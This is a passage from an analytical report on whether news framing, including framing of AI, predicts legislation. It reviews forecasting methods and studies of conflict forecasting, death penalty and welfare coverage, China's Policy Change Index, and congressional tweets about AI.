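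The test may also pick up a common cause of framing and policy. In Elvira's simplified example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, which do not affect each other. Someone who measures only heart rate and blood pressure may still find that one predicts the other. A product launch could play the same role in AI politics if it changed coverage within days and led to bills within months. Framing would then stop predicting bills whenever the frame spread for some other reason.

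An unmeasured step between coverage and policy is less of a problem. If coverage worries voters, who then press legislators for a bill, coverage still has a real, though indirect, effect. Measurement error, including text classifier errors, can create false links or hide real ones.

The test also does not account for the time needed to collect and code the articles, so a lead too short to use can still give a highly significant result.

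### What would a proper test look like?

In a proper test, the researcher writes down the design before looking at any outcomes, so that hindsight cannot shape it. The design specifies the newspapers, search terms, codebook and text measure, the index level that counts as a signal, what counts as a policy opening, and how soon the opening must follow the signal. *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen, 2026) compared dictionaries, topic models and other text methods for predicting armed conflict, and concluded that the choice of method should depend on the texts and other predictors available.

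The index for each quarter may use only data that existed at the time. This is difficult because archives add old articles later, and a classifier trained on articles from 2026 has learned how journalists wrote after the laws had passed. Any moving average and the threshold for a signal must also exclude later quarters.

The researcher also has to hold back later periods. With 40 quarters of data, they might fit the model to the first 24, forecast the 25th, and compare the forecast with what happened. They then add the 25th quarter, refit, forecast the 26th, and so on. This gives 16 forecasts, each for a quarter not yet used to fit the model.

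Forecasts based on framing have to beat simple alternatives, starting with the base rate of AI laws. If these laws are becoming more common, the researcher should calculate the base rate from recent quarters, since any index that rose over time would beat an outdated rate. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which describes a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, uses similarly simple benchmarks. One forecasts zero deaths everywhere, one repeats the last observed number, and another uses the past 12 months' numbers as its range of forecasts.

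Framing should also be tested against salience, measured by the number of AI articles, because counting articles takes much less work than coding them. The researcher should forecast with the article count alone, and then with the count and the framing index together. Framing adds information only if the second forecast is better.

### An invented example with 40 quarters

Suppose a country has 8 policy openings in 40 quarters. A framing index gives a signal in 12 of those quarters, and an opening occurs one quarter after 5 of the signals.

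| | Opening follows | No opening follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| No signal | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The index signalled 5 of the 8 openings, a hit rate of 62.5 percent. It also gave a signal in 7 of the 32 quarters without an opening, a false-alarm rate of 22 percent. An opening followed 5 of its 12 signals, a precision of 42 percent. As with rare frames, accuracy is misleading, because the index is right in 30 of the 40 quarters, while always predicting no opening would be right in 32.

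The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each quarter, the researcher subtracts the outcome (1 for an opening, 0 for none) from the forecast probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all quarters, and lower is better. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of 20 percent scores 0.8² = 0.64 in the 8 quarters with an opening and 0.2² = 0.04 in the other 32, for an average of 0.160.

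A forecaster who uses the index gives a 42 percent chance of an opening after a signal (5/12) and 11 percent otherwise (3/28). These forecasts score about 0.140, about 13 percent better than the base rate. The result also looks statistically significant, because 12 signals placed at random would catch five or more of the openings only about 4 percent of the time. But a researcher who tried ten unrelated indexes would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that did this well.

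Without two of its successful signals, the index would give 10 signals, 3 of them correct, and miss 5 openings. With the probabilities recalculated as 30 percent after a signal and 17 percent otherwise, the Brier score is about 0.157, and the gain over the base rate falls to about 2 percent. Random signals would do at least as well about 31 percent of the time. The sample is in effect 8 openings rather than 40 quarters, and coding two quarters differently would erase most of the result.

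Even the 2 percent overstates how well the index forecasts, because the forecaster took the probabilities from the same quarters they were scored on. Probabilities fitted this way can never score worse than the base rate. Suppose instead that the forecaster learned 42 and 11 percent from the first ten years, and the weaker record came from the next ten. The score for the second ten years would be 0.163, slightly worse than ignoring the index.

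Salience could also predict openings nearly as well as framing. If a plain count of AI articles gave 13 signals in the original 40 quarters and also caught five openings, it would score 0.144. The framing index would then do better only because it gave one fewer false alarm.

### Forecasting armed conflict from newspapers

Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, ran a test of this kind on a much larger scale. They used more than 700,000 articles about 185 countries from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Economist* to forecast outbreaks of armed conflict a year ahead. A topic model sorted the vocabulary into 15 topics, such as economics, sport and justice, and they calculated each topic's share of the coverage of each country in each year. They chose not to use the number of articles, although it also tends to rise before a conflict. This choice resembles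 measuring framing separately from salience, although topics are not the same as frames.

To forecast 1996, they fitted both the topic model and the forecasting equation to data through 1995. They then repeated the procedure with one more year of data each time, up to the forecast for 2014.

Mueller and Rauh also separated where conflicts break out from when. Countries that have had a civil war are likely to have another, so a model can do well just by naming the same countries every year. They therefore scored each model again after removing each country's average risk. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a case followed by an outbreak gets a higher risk score than a case followed by peace. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

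| Model for civil war | AUC, all information | AUC, timing only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper topics | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Economic and political variables | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Event data with economic and political variables | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Country averages only | 0.81 | 0.46 |

A study of AI laws across US states faces the same problem. States with large technology industries might have both more machine-superiority coverage and more AI bills, so an index could look accurate even if it couldn't predict when a bill was coming.

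At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the newspaper model predicted about 80 percent of civil war outbreaks. But because outbreaks are so rare, only about one warning in ten was correct when the model relied on timing alone. For smaller armed conflicts, the timing score was 0.73.

Much of the predictive information came from topics unrelated to violence. When Mueller and Rauh removed all the conflict topics, the timing score for civil war fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. News about courts and justice, for example, became less common in the year before a conflict. By analogy, a decline in the human-superiority frame might be as useful for predicting AI laws as a rise in the machine-superiority frame.

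A later working paper, *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021), used over 4 million articles to make monthly conflict forecasts for 2005 to 2020. Across all cases, text alone had an AUC of 0.84. Three measures of how long it had been since a country last had various levels of battle deaths scored 0.92, and adding the text did not improve on that. But in countries with no battle deaths for at least ten years, these measures scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while text scored 0.79.

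If AI policy works in a similar way, framing should be most useful before a government passes its first AI law. Once a legislature passes AI laws every session, its own record may be all a forecaster needs. This is only an analogy, and Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 outbreaks to study, while few governments have passed more than a handful of AI laws.

The same paper shows that a variable thought to cause an outcome may not help predict it. Commodity prices are central to recent research on what causes conflict, but adding them did not consistently improve the forecasts. Statisticians had also later revised some standard economic and political variables, so the "past" values contained information that was not available at the time.

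The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to a warning. Mueller and Rauh assumed that a conflict costs $100 billion and that a $1 billion intervention prevents one in four. Under those assumptions, intervening was worthwhile once the risk of conflict reached about 5 percent. If interventions worked only one time in twenty, the threshold rose to nearly 20 percent. A company that would respond to an AI policy warning by reading a few draft bills can tolerate many more false alarms than one that would redesign its product.

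*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a public dataset that the researchers update every month. When the model forecasts the coming 12 months, it can be trained only on earlier forecasts whose 12 months have already ended. A model that forecast in January 2024 whether an AI law would pass within a year could therefore be trained on the forecast from January 2023, but not the one from June 2023, because its 12 months had not yet ended.

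For all outbreaks, the model combining text and conflict history was right in over 80 percent of its warnings while catching more than half of the armed conflicts in the following year. For outbreaks after five years of peace, only about 20 percent of warnings were right at a threshold that caught 20 percent of the conflicts. The test was not fully independent, because Mueller and colleagues tuned the model's settings on data from 2010 to 2014 and included those years in the evaluation.

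Their text-only model correctly classified 82 percent of escalations in violence but only 19 percent of de-escalations. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), which forecasts conflicts from news agency reports, also found a considerable difference in how well the two could be predicted. An index that predicts new AI rules might therefore fail to predict their delay or repeal.

### How to date a single case

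Most governments have passed too few AI laws for a statistical test, so much of the evidence has to come from the histories of individual laws. To keep these comparable, a researcher can date three things in the same way each time:

- The framing shift is the first period of a lasting change in the frame's share of coverage. If the data give only a range of dates, the researcher keeps the range.
- The first formal step is the first public, official act aimed at that particular rule, such as a consultation, a white paper or a bill.
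- Adoption is the final vote or signature, not the date when the rule takes effect.

The researcher then separately compares the shift with the first formal step and with adoption. The shift is leading if it came before that step, lagging if it came after, and simultaneous if both fall in the same quarter or their date ranges overlap. With yearly data, a shift and a step in the same year count as simultaneous because the data cannot show their order.

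For forecasting, the researcher also needs to record when somebody could first have confirmed the shift. A change proves to be lasting only after it has lasted for a while. Suppose a shift began in early 2020 but analysts could not have confirmed it until late 2020:

| | Consultation, summer 2020 | Adoption, spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift begins, early 2020 | Leading | Leading |
| Analysts can confirm it, late 2020 | Lagging | Leading |

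A framing shift that precedes a law's adoption is easier to find than one that precedes the first formal step, but it is less valuable because the consultation paper had already shown that a law was possible. Even when the shift precedes the first formal step, the researcher still has to compare it with cases where the frame spread and no law followed.

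## Has news framing forecast legislation on other subjects?

Three computer scientists at North Carolina State University have made the strongest claims that framing comes before legislation. In *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018), Sheshadri, Hang and Singh call framing "a causal precursor" to federal law. In *Framing Matters*, a draft from the same year, they report a program that identified years of legislative activity almost perfectly. Both titles are misleading because, for most topics, the researchers predicted laws from the number of articles and how similar the articles were to one another.

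### What did the 2018 papers measure?

For *The Causal Link*, Sheshadri and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 articles on about 50 topics from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. They looked for "prenatal periods", when a topic had many articles that were also unusually similar to one another. About 42 percent of the federal laws they considered, from around 1990 onwards, followed such a period. But they don't report how often these periods occurred without a law following. If 42 percent of years with no law also followed such a period, the periods would be useless for forecasting. Across topics, their Granger tests had a median F-statistic of 5.63, above the 4.45 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

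They measured framing separately, in two ways. One was the average sentiment of adjectives and adverbs, which is closer to tone than to a frame. The other was the number of keywords needed to tell a year's articles from earlier ones. For surveillance in 2013, the only keyword needed was "Snowden", the name of the contractor who leaked US intelligence files that June. That keyword identifies the leak rather than how journalists presented it.

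*Framing Matters* detected framing changes by comparing keywords from two long periods. Smoking coverage from 2001 to 2017, for example, differed from 1990s coverage in keywords such as "surgeon general" and "insurance plan", which fits a move from personal rights to health. Periods this long cannot show whether a shift came before or after a particular law. The paper also scored the detector on the same data used to choose its settings, so the high score is probably inflated.

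The researchers predicted legislation from yearly changes in the number of articles, their average sentiment and their similarity. The program was right for 13 of 14 years on surveillance and five of seven on the web standard HTML5, which had been involved in a Facebook data leak. On child privacy, it had a perfect F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of legislative years identified. The overall score of 0.96 is hard to reconcile with the results for individual topics, because the five topics would average at most about 0.93 even if cyberbullying, for which the researchers give no score, had a perfect one.

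The researchers tested the program on data they had left out of its training, but the training data could include data from later years, which a real forecaster would not have had. The program also seems to have used news from the same year as the law, including reports about the law itself.

### Eight topics in the journal version

The next year, Sheshadri and Singh (2019) published a revised version, *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news*, in *Science Advances*. They renamed the prenatal periods "hyperconcentrated" and dropped the 42 percent figure. They wrote "G-cause" throughout to make clear that they meant Granger causality, and acknowledged that their analysis "does not disprove reverse causality". They reported eight cases, which Sheshadri's dissertation, *Toward a Unified Model of News Influence on Public Interest and Legislation* (2019), describes in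 detail.

| Topic | Years | What counted as legislation | Lag in years | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child privacy | 1990–1999 | 10 for the 1998 law; regulator's press statements in other years | 1 | 96.99 | 12.25 |
| Surveillance | From 2003 | 1 for 2014 and 2015, otherwise 0 | 1 | 136.32 | 9.65 |
| Cyberbullying, US | 2003–2016 | State laws per year | 1 | 13.13 | 4.46 |
| Cyberbullying, UK | 2003–2015 | Law against revenge pornography | 2 | 39.23 | 7.56 |
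| Drones | 2003–2012 | First federal law | 1 | 7.29 | 5.59 |
| LGBT rights | 1996–2015 | State laws per year | 6 | 4.27 | 3.10 |
| Abortion | 2000–2003 | 1 for the 2003 law, otherwise 0 | 1 | 26.87 | 21.19 |
| Housing | 2004–2008 | 1 for the 2008 law, otherwise 0 | 1 | 22.94 | 18.51 |

The abortion result is based on the similarity of articles and the other seven on their number, so none of the eight tests framing. The researchers did find that keyword density predicted legislation on surveillance. On LGBT rights, less negative wording predicted public approval, while the number of articles predicted state laws. But negative wording also fell in 2004–2005 in coverage of smoking and child privacy, and Sheshadri and Singh suspect that a quirk of their news source explains the drop.

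All eight results are statistically significant, but the researchers chose topics that had both a new law and a period of concentrated news. They have no cases of concentrated news without a law, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from their data. They also chose search terms with hindsight, pairing "surveillance" with "privacy" because they already knew that privacy had become the dominant concern.

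Some of the series are far too short for the test. With one lag, five years of housing data provide four usable years, and a standard test must estimate three coefficients from them. That leaves one degree of freedom, so F would have to exceed about 161 to be significant, not 18.51. For LGBT rights, six lags leave 14 usable years for 13 coefficients.

Multiple testing makes this worse. The dissertation lists the shortest lag at which either the number or the similarity of articles gave a significant result. Two measures at six lags make 12 tests, which would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive if they were independent. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but the dissertation reports no correction.

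It is also unclear whether the news came first. Coverage of child privacy peaked in volume, similarity and negative wording in 1998, the year Congress passed the law, so yearly data cannot show whether the coverage preceded the law or reported on it. *Framing Matters* dates the first drone law to 2015, while the dissertation dates it to 2012, the last year of its data. In both versions, coverage peaks in the same year as the law.

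For surveillance, the Snowden leak may have caused both the change in news framing and the legislation. Of 48 articles in 2013, 31 were mainly about Snowden, and members of Congress introduced the USA Freedom Act that October. Someone who had read about the leak would have had the same warning without measuring any text.

Sheshadri and Singh tried to rule out politicians as the source by counting mentions of each topic in party platforms. Platforms appear only every four years, so they estimated the counts for the years in between by linear interpolation. Three topics were not in the platforms. A count like this would also miss two years of committee work on a bill.

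*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment with 48 mostly small news outlets, in which the researchers randomly chose when groups of outlets would publish articles on agreed subjects. Over the following week, Twitter posts in the same broad policy areas increased by about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. Because the dates were random, the increase can be attributed to the articles rather than to outside events. This is good evidence that news affects public discussion, but weaker evidence that it affects legislation, because laws are much harder to produce than posts.

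### Death sentences and the innocence frame

Research on the US death penalty provides better evidence that coverage can change before policy. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun coded 3,939 *New York Times* abstracts from 1960 to 2005 for 65 arguments. For decades, most of the debate was about morality and the constitution. Then an innocence frame became dominant, in which the main problem was that courts might execute the wrong person by mistake. The newspaper ran 30 stories on capital punishment in 1996, mostly about opinions or events favouring its use. In 2000 it ran 235, most of them highly critical.

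Juries imposed 317 death sentences in 1996 and 128 in 2005. Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether news coverage helped explain such changes. They calculated the coverage's "net tone", the number of stories favouring the death penalty minus the number against it, and predicted each year's death sentences from the previous year's sentences, net tone, homicides and public opinion.

A net increase of ten favourable stories predicted about 4.5 more death sentences the next year and 6.6 over about four years. Net tone, the number of favourable stories minus unfavourable ones, fell from +36 in 1992 to −105 in 2000. In the model, that drop is associated with 64 fewer sentences in the short term and 93 fewer in the long term. A typical change in net tone had about four times the effect of a typical change in homicides.

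The researchers also tested whether the number of people exonerated from death row, rather than news coverage, had changed juries' behaviour, and found no detectable effect. Exonerations had become somewhat more frequent, but coverage of them had grown far more. Someone exonerated between 1999 and 2005 received an average of 40 stories in major newspapers, compared with three for someone exonerated between 1973 and 1991. DNA evidence played a substantial part in only 19 of 130 exonerations, so new technology does not explain much of the change either.

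This is a serious attempt to separate framing from events, but the result is less secure than the researchers suggest. In the models that include exonerations, which start in 1973, the effect of net tone is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The researchers fitted the models to all the available years, without holding any back to test forecasts. The models also omit changes in sentencing law, such as the spread of life imprisonment without parole.

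Net tone also mixes framing with salience. Forty stories in favour and 60 against give a net tone of −20, while twice as many stories with the same balance give −40. Some of the apparent effect of tone could therefore come from the larger number of stories around 2000.

The timing also complicates the claim that a new frame changed policy. Death sentences began to fall in 1997, but the surge in innocence coverage began in 1999, so a forecaster who tracked only the innocence frame would have missed the start of the decline. Coverage had changed in another way before the decline, with stories after 1993 paying more attention to defendants and less to victims.

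Some of the effect may have come through public opinion. *The Discovery of Innocence*, a draft chapter on opinion by Baumgartner and colleagues, reports that the tone of coverage explained recent falls in support for the death penalty better than the declining homicide rate did. The publisher's description of their 2008 book, *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*, traces the shift to legal clinics and "innocence projects" that investigated possible wrongful convictions. The growth of these groups might have been an earlier warning than newspaper coverage.

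### The poor as victims or cheats

Spending on poverty is closer to legislation, because Congress and state legislatures must approve much of it. Rose and Baumgartner (2012), in *Framing the Poor*, used keyword searches to trace five frames in *New York Times* articles from 1960 onwards. They called three frames "generous": misery and neglect, economic and physical barriers, and social disorder. The two "stingy" frames presented the poor as lazy or as cheats.

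In the early 1960s, over 90 percent of the frames were generous. The cheating frame grew quickly in the 1970s and then declined, while the laziness frame kept growing and was the largest of the five by the early twenty-first century. Rose and Baumgartner compared the frames with an index of government generosity, which adjusts spending on the poor for the severity of poverty. They report that the stinginess of coverage on its own predicts this index very well.

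Two slowly drifting series can produce a result like this by chance. Rose and Baumgartner could not identify a single date for the framing shift, so it is hard to say how many years it preceded a change in spending. They also had no suitable measure of public opinion.

Their later summary, *We are no more or less generous to the poor now*, concludes that US policy was about as generous as it had been in 1960, even though the framing was very different. This makes a simple link between framing and spending less convincing. One possible explanation is that policy follows framing after a delay. Poverty programmes grew from about 3 to 8 percent of government spending between 1960 and 1975, after coverage had already been sympathetic. If so, the delay lasts years, and a forecaster would need to know roughly how many.

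There are several rival explanations. Ronald Reagan talked about an alleged welfare cheat at every stop of his 1976 presidential campaign, so newspapers may have taken the frame from politicians. Rose and Baumgartner also cite the political scientist Lawrence Mead, who studied witnesses at congressional hearings on welfare. Arguments for work requirements and safeguards against cheating rose from about 20 percent of the total in the 1960s to over 80 percent in the 1980s and 1990s. Legislators were hearing a similar change directly and may not have needed to learn of it from newspapers. The Washington think tank CEPR (2013) cites Martin Gilens, who argued that the press had exaggerated the link between poverty and Black Americans, and that the resulting misperceptions influenced policy. If he is right, a count of frames that ignores race will miss part of the media's influence.

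A journal referee also disputed the coding, objecting in *R&R*, a review of the manuscript, that earlier research gave no reason to treat social disorder as a generous frame. Rose and Baumgartner replied that their choice made the shift look smaller. The objection still matters for forecasting, because riots preceded more generous policies in the 1960s but not in the 1990s.

### A newspaper that belongs to the ruling party

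*Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) presents an explicit leading indicator, the Policy Change Index. It uses the full text of the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, from 1951 onwards.

Chan and Zhong trained a neural network to predict which articles the editors would put on the front page. In Dataconomy's *Machine learning with a twist* (2018), they explain that these placements provide a huge supply of ready-made labels. The network learns the editors' priorities from older articles and then makes predictions for newer ones. In an article for MLconf, a machine-learning conference, they explain that they use the fall in accuracy on newer articles as the signal. Most people who build a classifier would treat that fall as a fault to correct.

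Suppose the network correctly classifies 80 percent of articles from the older period but only 60 percent from the new quarter. The index would rise, because the drop may mean that editors have started putting different subjects on the front page. It would rise in the same way whether the party was preparing to open the economy or close it, so someone would have to read the articles to find out which. The index measures changes in priorities, which are closer to salience than to framing.

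The Policy Change Index newsletter reports that the index "often spikes months before policy changes take place". Its examples don't show how often the index spikes when no policy change follows, which a forecaster would also need to know. A new editor or a pandemic could also change the front page. Chan and Zhong published the index in October 2018, so they already knew the history of nearly the whole period when they designed it.

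In *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, Zhong (2024) writes that he had concluded from the index that China would not make substantial concessions in its 2019 trade talks with the United States. The talks failed two weeks after this forecast, but someone who always predicted no major change would also have been right.

There is good reason to expect newspaper coverage in China to shift before policy does, because the party controls both. The Policy Change Index project page explains that the party often prepares the public before it changes policy. Before the economic reforms that followed Mao's death, for example, the government made considerable efforts to promote the idea of reform. Articles in the party's newspaper can therefore reveal plans that already exist. An independent newspaper does not have this role, so in Europe or the United States, a government's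 consultation papers and speeches are a closer equivalent than the front page of *The New York Times*.

### When protests and earlier laws came first

News about police violence changed in the opposite order. For *To Protect and To Serve*, Ziems and Yang (2021) collected about 82,000 articles on more than 7,000 killings by US police from 2013 to 2020. Their program recorded whether each article mentioned things such as the victim's race, that the victim was unarmed, or the wider problem of police violence. It used grammar to tell descriptions of the victim from descriptions of the officer.

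They compared these frames with the daily number of protests from 2017 onwards. Protests predicted mentions of race one day later (p = 0.019), and at a two-day lag they predicted mentions of both race (p = 0.038) and unarmed victims (p = 0.002). Protests did not significantly predict mentions of the wider problem, and none of the frames significantly predicted protests.

The effect was small, with correlations below 0.1. Only the result for unarmed victims would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. A widely reported killing could also have set off the protests and changed the coverage of other killings, although Ziems and Yang removed articles about 15 of the best-known cases. Still, if a protest changed coverage within two days and led to a law a year later, the framing would look like the cause of the law in a test with yearly data, and the protest's role would not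 show.

Legislation can also change framing. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest, 2021) used topic models to study more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions in 49 US states between 1996 and 2013. Newspapers changed how they discussed the practical consequences of restrictions when other states had already adopted them, but those earlier laws did not predict how newspapers discussed whether restrictions were justified.

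A framing shift may come before a law in one state because journalists are reacting to laws in other states. The shift could still be useful to a forecaster, but only if it predicts new laws better than a count of the states that have already acted. The type of frame also matters, because an increase in articles about how a ban works in practice may be a sign that the policy is spreading, while moral arguments may continue much as before.

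### Does AI meet the conditions under which framing led?

The death penalty is the strongest evidence among these cases that framing can be a leading indicator, but it had advantages that AI legislation lacks. Prosecutors and jurors made many decisions every year and could act on their doubts without waiting for a new law, whereas legislators have to draft an AI law and win a majority for it. The machine-superiority frame might more directly influence a hospital's decision to buy a diagnostic program, or a jury's verdict in a lawsuit against an AI company, but a count of laws would include neither.

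The frames in the death penalty and welfare debates also implied a remedy. If courts convict innocent people, juries should be more cautious, and if claimants cheat, the government should pay them less. The machine-superiority frame implies no particular remedy, so researchers would probably do better to count narrower frames that combine it with a specific harm and remedy, such as the claim that software is replacing workers and the government should protect them.

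In both debates, the new frames also lasted for years. Neither of the two increases that have been dated in claims about AI outperforming or replacing people clearly lasted, so it is uncertain whether the AI debate meets this condition.

China is an exception because the party also controls how the *People's Daily* covers AI, so a change in how prominently the newspaper presents AI could be an early sign of a new policy there. The smoking and police studies are more relevant to the United States, because AI news there also reacts to sudden events and states pass their own AI laws. Newspapers in one state may therefore take their framing from a law in another. Any test of whether framing predicts US AI legislation should include recent events and earlier state laws as competing predictors.

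## Did talk about AI in the press and among the public lead talk in legislatures?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) comes closest to answering this question for AI. It compares tweets about AI by members of Congress with tweets by the public and articles in *The New York Times* from 2017 to 2019. Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the newspaper or the public paid it more attention, but there was little sign that the newspaper's or the public's attention came first. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on data from after the launch of ChatGPT.

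### Three sources and three frames

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *Times* articles that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". For Congress, he found Twitter accounts for 639 of the 645 members and searched their tweets for a longer list of terms, including "algorithm", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". Members posted about 1.1 million tweets in the three years. Only 1,477 of these were about AI, and fewer than half of the members posted any tweets about it.

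He then looked for three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame stresses social and ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy, and the competition frame presents AI as a contest between countries, especially the United States and China. A tweet or article counted towards a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's dictionary, and it could count towards several.

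| Source | About AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets, and the competition frame grew to about a quarter. In the *Times*, the share of AI articles with the ethics frame rose from around 70 percent to over 90 percent. The ethics frame's share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so public tweets are unlikely to have caused the change in Congress.

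These are the closest the study comes to framing shifts, but Schiff did not test whether the shift in the *Times* came before the one in Congress. His models use the weekly number of messages with each frame, not the frame's share. Most of them also use week-to-week changes, which largely removes slow trends. He considered an error correction model but decided against it because long-term dynamics were not his main interest.

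### What rose in the same week?

Schiff first ran a separate regression for each pair of sources, accounting for how each week's count depends on earlier weeks. The table shows how much one source's count rose above its weekly average in the same week that another's rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average).

| Source that rose | Change in | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
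|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 3.7% (p = 0.733) |
| *Times* | Congress | 13.1% (p = 0.024) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |
| Congress | *Times* | 8.5% (p = 0.010) | 9.0% (p = 0.003) | 6.1% (p = 0.119) | 1.2% (p = 0.740) |
| Congress | Public | 2.4% (p = 0.002) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) | 1.4% (p = 0.694) |

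The 13.1 percent rise associated with *Times* coverage amounts to 0.87 extra tweets a week from all of Congress, and the public's larger effect amounts to 1.49. The p-value for *Times* coverage implies that it accounted for only about 3 percent of the weekly variation in Congress's AI tweets. Schiff notes that earlier research on 100 policy topics had not found the general public leading Congress, so AI would be an exception.

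Talk about AI in the *Times* and among the public, measured by tweets using #AI, showed no significant relationship in either direction (p = 0.90 and 0.83). This is a problem for Schiff, who treats the newspaper mainly as a proxy for public opinion. But people who use #AI are not typical of the public either. He acknowledges that Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated and more urban than the population, and those who tweet about AI probably differ from the academics and campaigners who focus on its ethics.

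None of the pairs showed a significant effect for ethics or competition. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public and the press only when they emphasise the economic side of AI. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion for ethics. An increase in ethics articles in the *Times* was associated with 13.6 percent more ethics tweets from Congress, about the same as the figure for AI as a whole. The estimate is imprecise because Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, and chance could easily explain the gap between it and the 18.0 percent for innovation. In the email experiment with state legislators, ethical messages also attracted as much engagement as economic ones.

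The competition estimates are close to zero, but they are imprecise too, because Congress posted less than one tweet a week about competition. Schiff suggests that members may rely on military and geopolitical experts for this subject. If so, a forecaster would learn more from defence committees than from newspapers.

### Why a bigger effect does not show who led

Both regressions measure how closely the same two counts, Congress's and the public's, moved together in the same week, which is why their p-values are almost identical. The percentages differ, at 22.4 in one direction and 2.4 in the other, because Congress's count is small and erratic while the public's is large and fairly steady. Schiff instead takes the difference as a sign that the public influenced Congress much more than Congress influenced the public.

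Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that the correlation between the two counts is 0.2, that Congress averages 7 AI tweets a week with a standard deviation of 7, and that the public averages 31,000 with a standard deviation of 3,700. In a simple regression, the expected change in one count is the correlation multiplied by that count's own standard deviation:

- When public tweets rise by one standard deviation, Congress posts 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 more tweets, or 20 percent.
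- When Congress's tweets rise by one standard deviation, the public posts 0.2 × 3,700 = 740 more tweets, or 2.4 percent.

These results are close to Schiff's, but the example doesn't show who moved first. Neither do the figures of 13.1 percent for Congress and 8.5 percent for the *Times*.

An outside event could also produce both rises. If a Senate committee holds a hearing on AI, its members will tweet about it and the *Times* may report on it that week. Schiff warns that his regressions leave out such events and that readers can't safely treat the results as evidence of cause. But he adds that politicians probably learn about AI mostly from the media, the public and one another, which seems doubtful for people who hold hearings and write bills. His search terms for Congress include "AV START", the name of a Senate bill on self-driving vehicles, so some of the tweets he counted were probably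 about legislation that already existed.

Members of Congress may also tweet to get into the news. *All the Tweets Fit to Print* (2026), which is not about AI, examines whether this works, using about 1.5 million congressional tweets from 2021 to 2023 and 1.4 million news articles. When it works, coverage rises after the tweets, and a researcher with weekly data could easily mistake the coverage for the cause of the tweets.

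### Did one week's coverage predict the next week's tweets?

When Schiff used only the counts from one, two or three weeks earlier, he found "decreasing and insignificant effects". When the models were compared on a statistical criterion, those that left out earlier weeks also did better.

His vector autoregression, which models all three sources together with two weekly lags, looks more promising. Public tweets account for about 9 to 10 percent of the variance in Congress's attention to AI, and the *Times* accounts for 4 to 5 percent. Congress and the *Times* together explain only 1 or 2 percent of the variance in public tweets, and Congress and public tweets together explain only 1 or 2 percent of the variance in *Times* articles. Congress's estimated response to a surprise rise in *Times* coverage is positive but borderline, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

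The two sets of results may not conflict. The order of the sources affects how such a model divides unexpected changes that occur in the same week, and Schiff does not give his order. If he listed the public first, much of the public's 9 to 10 percent could reflect the same-week relationship. Running the model with Congress first would show how much of the public's apparent lead remains.

Daily data might show who moved first within a week, but Congress as a whole posted only about one AI tweet a day. Schiff used weekly totals partly for this reason and partly because he expected politicians to respond within days or weeks.

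A short lead over tweets would be of little use, because tweets are the kind of symbolic act that Walgrave and Van Aelst found the press affects most. If *Times* coverage is associated with less than one extra tweet a week, it is unlikely to predict votes well. But Schiff's model has only two weekly lags, so it can only detect quick reactions and would miss a new frame that took a year to lead to a hearing.

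### Was it framing or the number of articles?

The innovation dictionary contains common words and word stems such as "business", "growth", "billion", "chang" and "potential". Almost any long newspaper article will contain at least one of these, whatever it says about AI, though a tweet may well contain none. Because the dictionary matched about 90 percent of the *Times* articles, the weekly number of "innovation" articles is nearly the same series as the weekly number of AI articles. The 18.0 percent result therefore shows mainly that Congress tweeted more about AI's economic side when the *Times* wrote more about AI, which is at most an effect of salience.

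The other two dictionaries have the same problem to a lesser degree. "Trust", "threat" and "safe" count towards ethics, and "ahead", "war" and "China" count towards competition, wherever they appear in the article. Imbrie and colleagues counted a frame only when one of its terms appeared near a mention of AI, and they found at least one of their four frames in under 3 percent of articles.

The dictionaries work better on tweets. Schiff hand-coded 1,000 public tweets and 1,000 congressional tweets, and between 86 and 98 percent of the tweets the dictionaries assigned to a frame belonged there. The dictionaries identified 95 percent of the public's tweets that used the innovation frame but only 70 percent of those that used the ethics frame, which would make it harder to detect any effect of public concern about ethics. For the *Times*, he checked how the newspaper used individual keywords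 but did not measure how often the dictionaries classified whole articles correctly.

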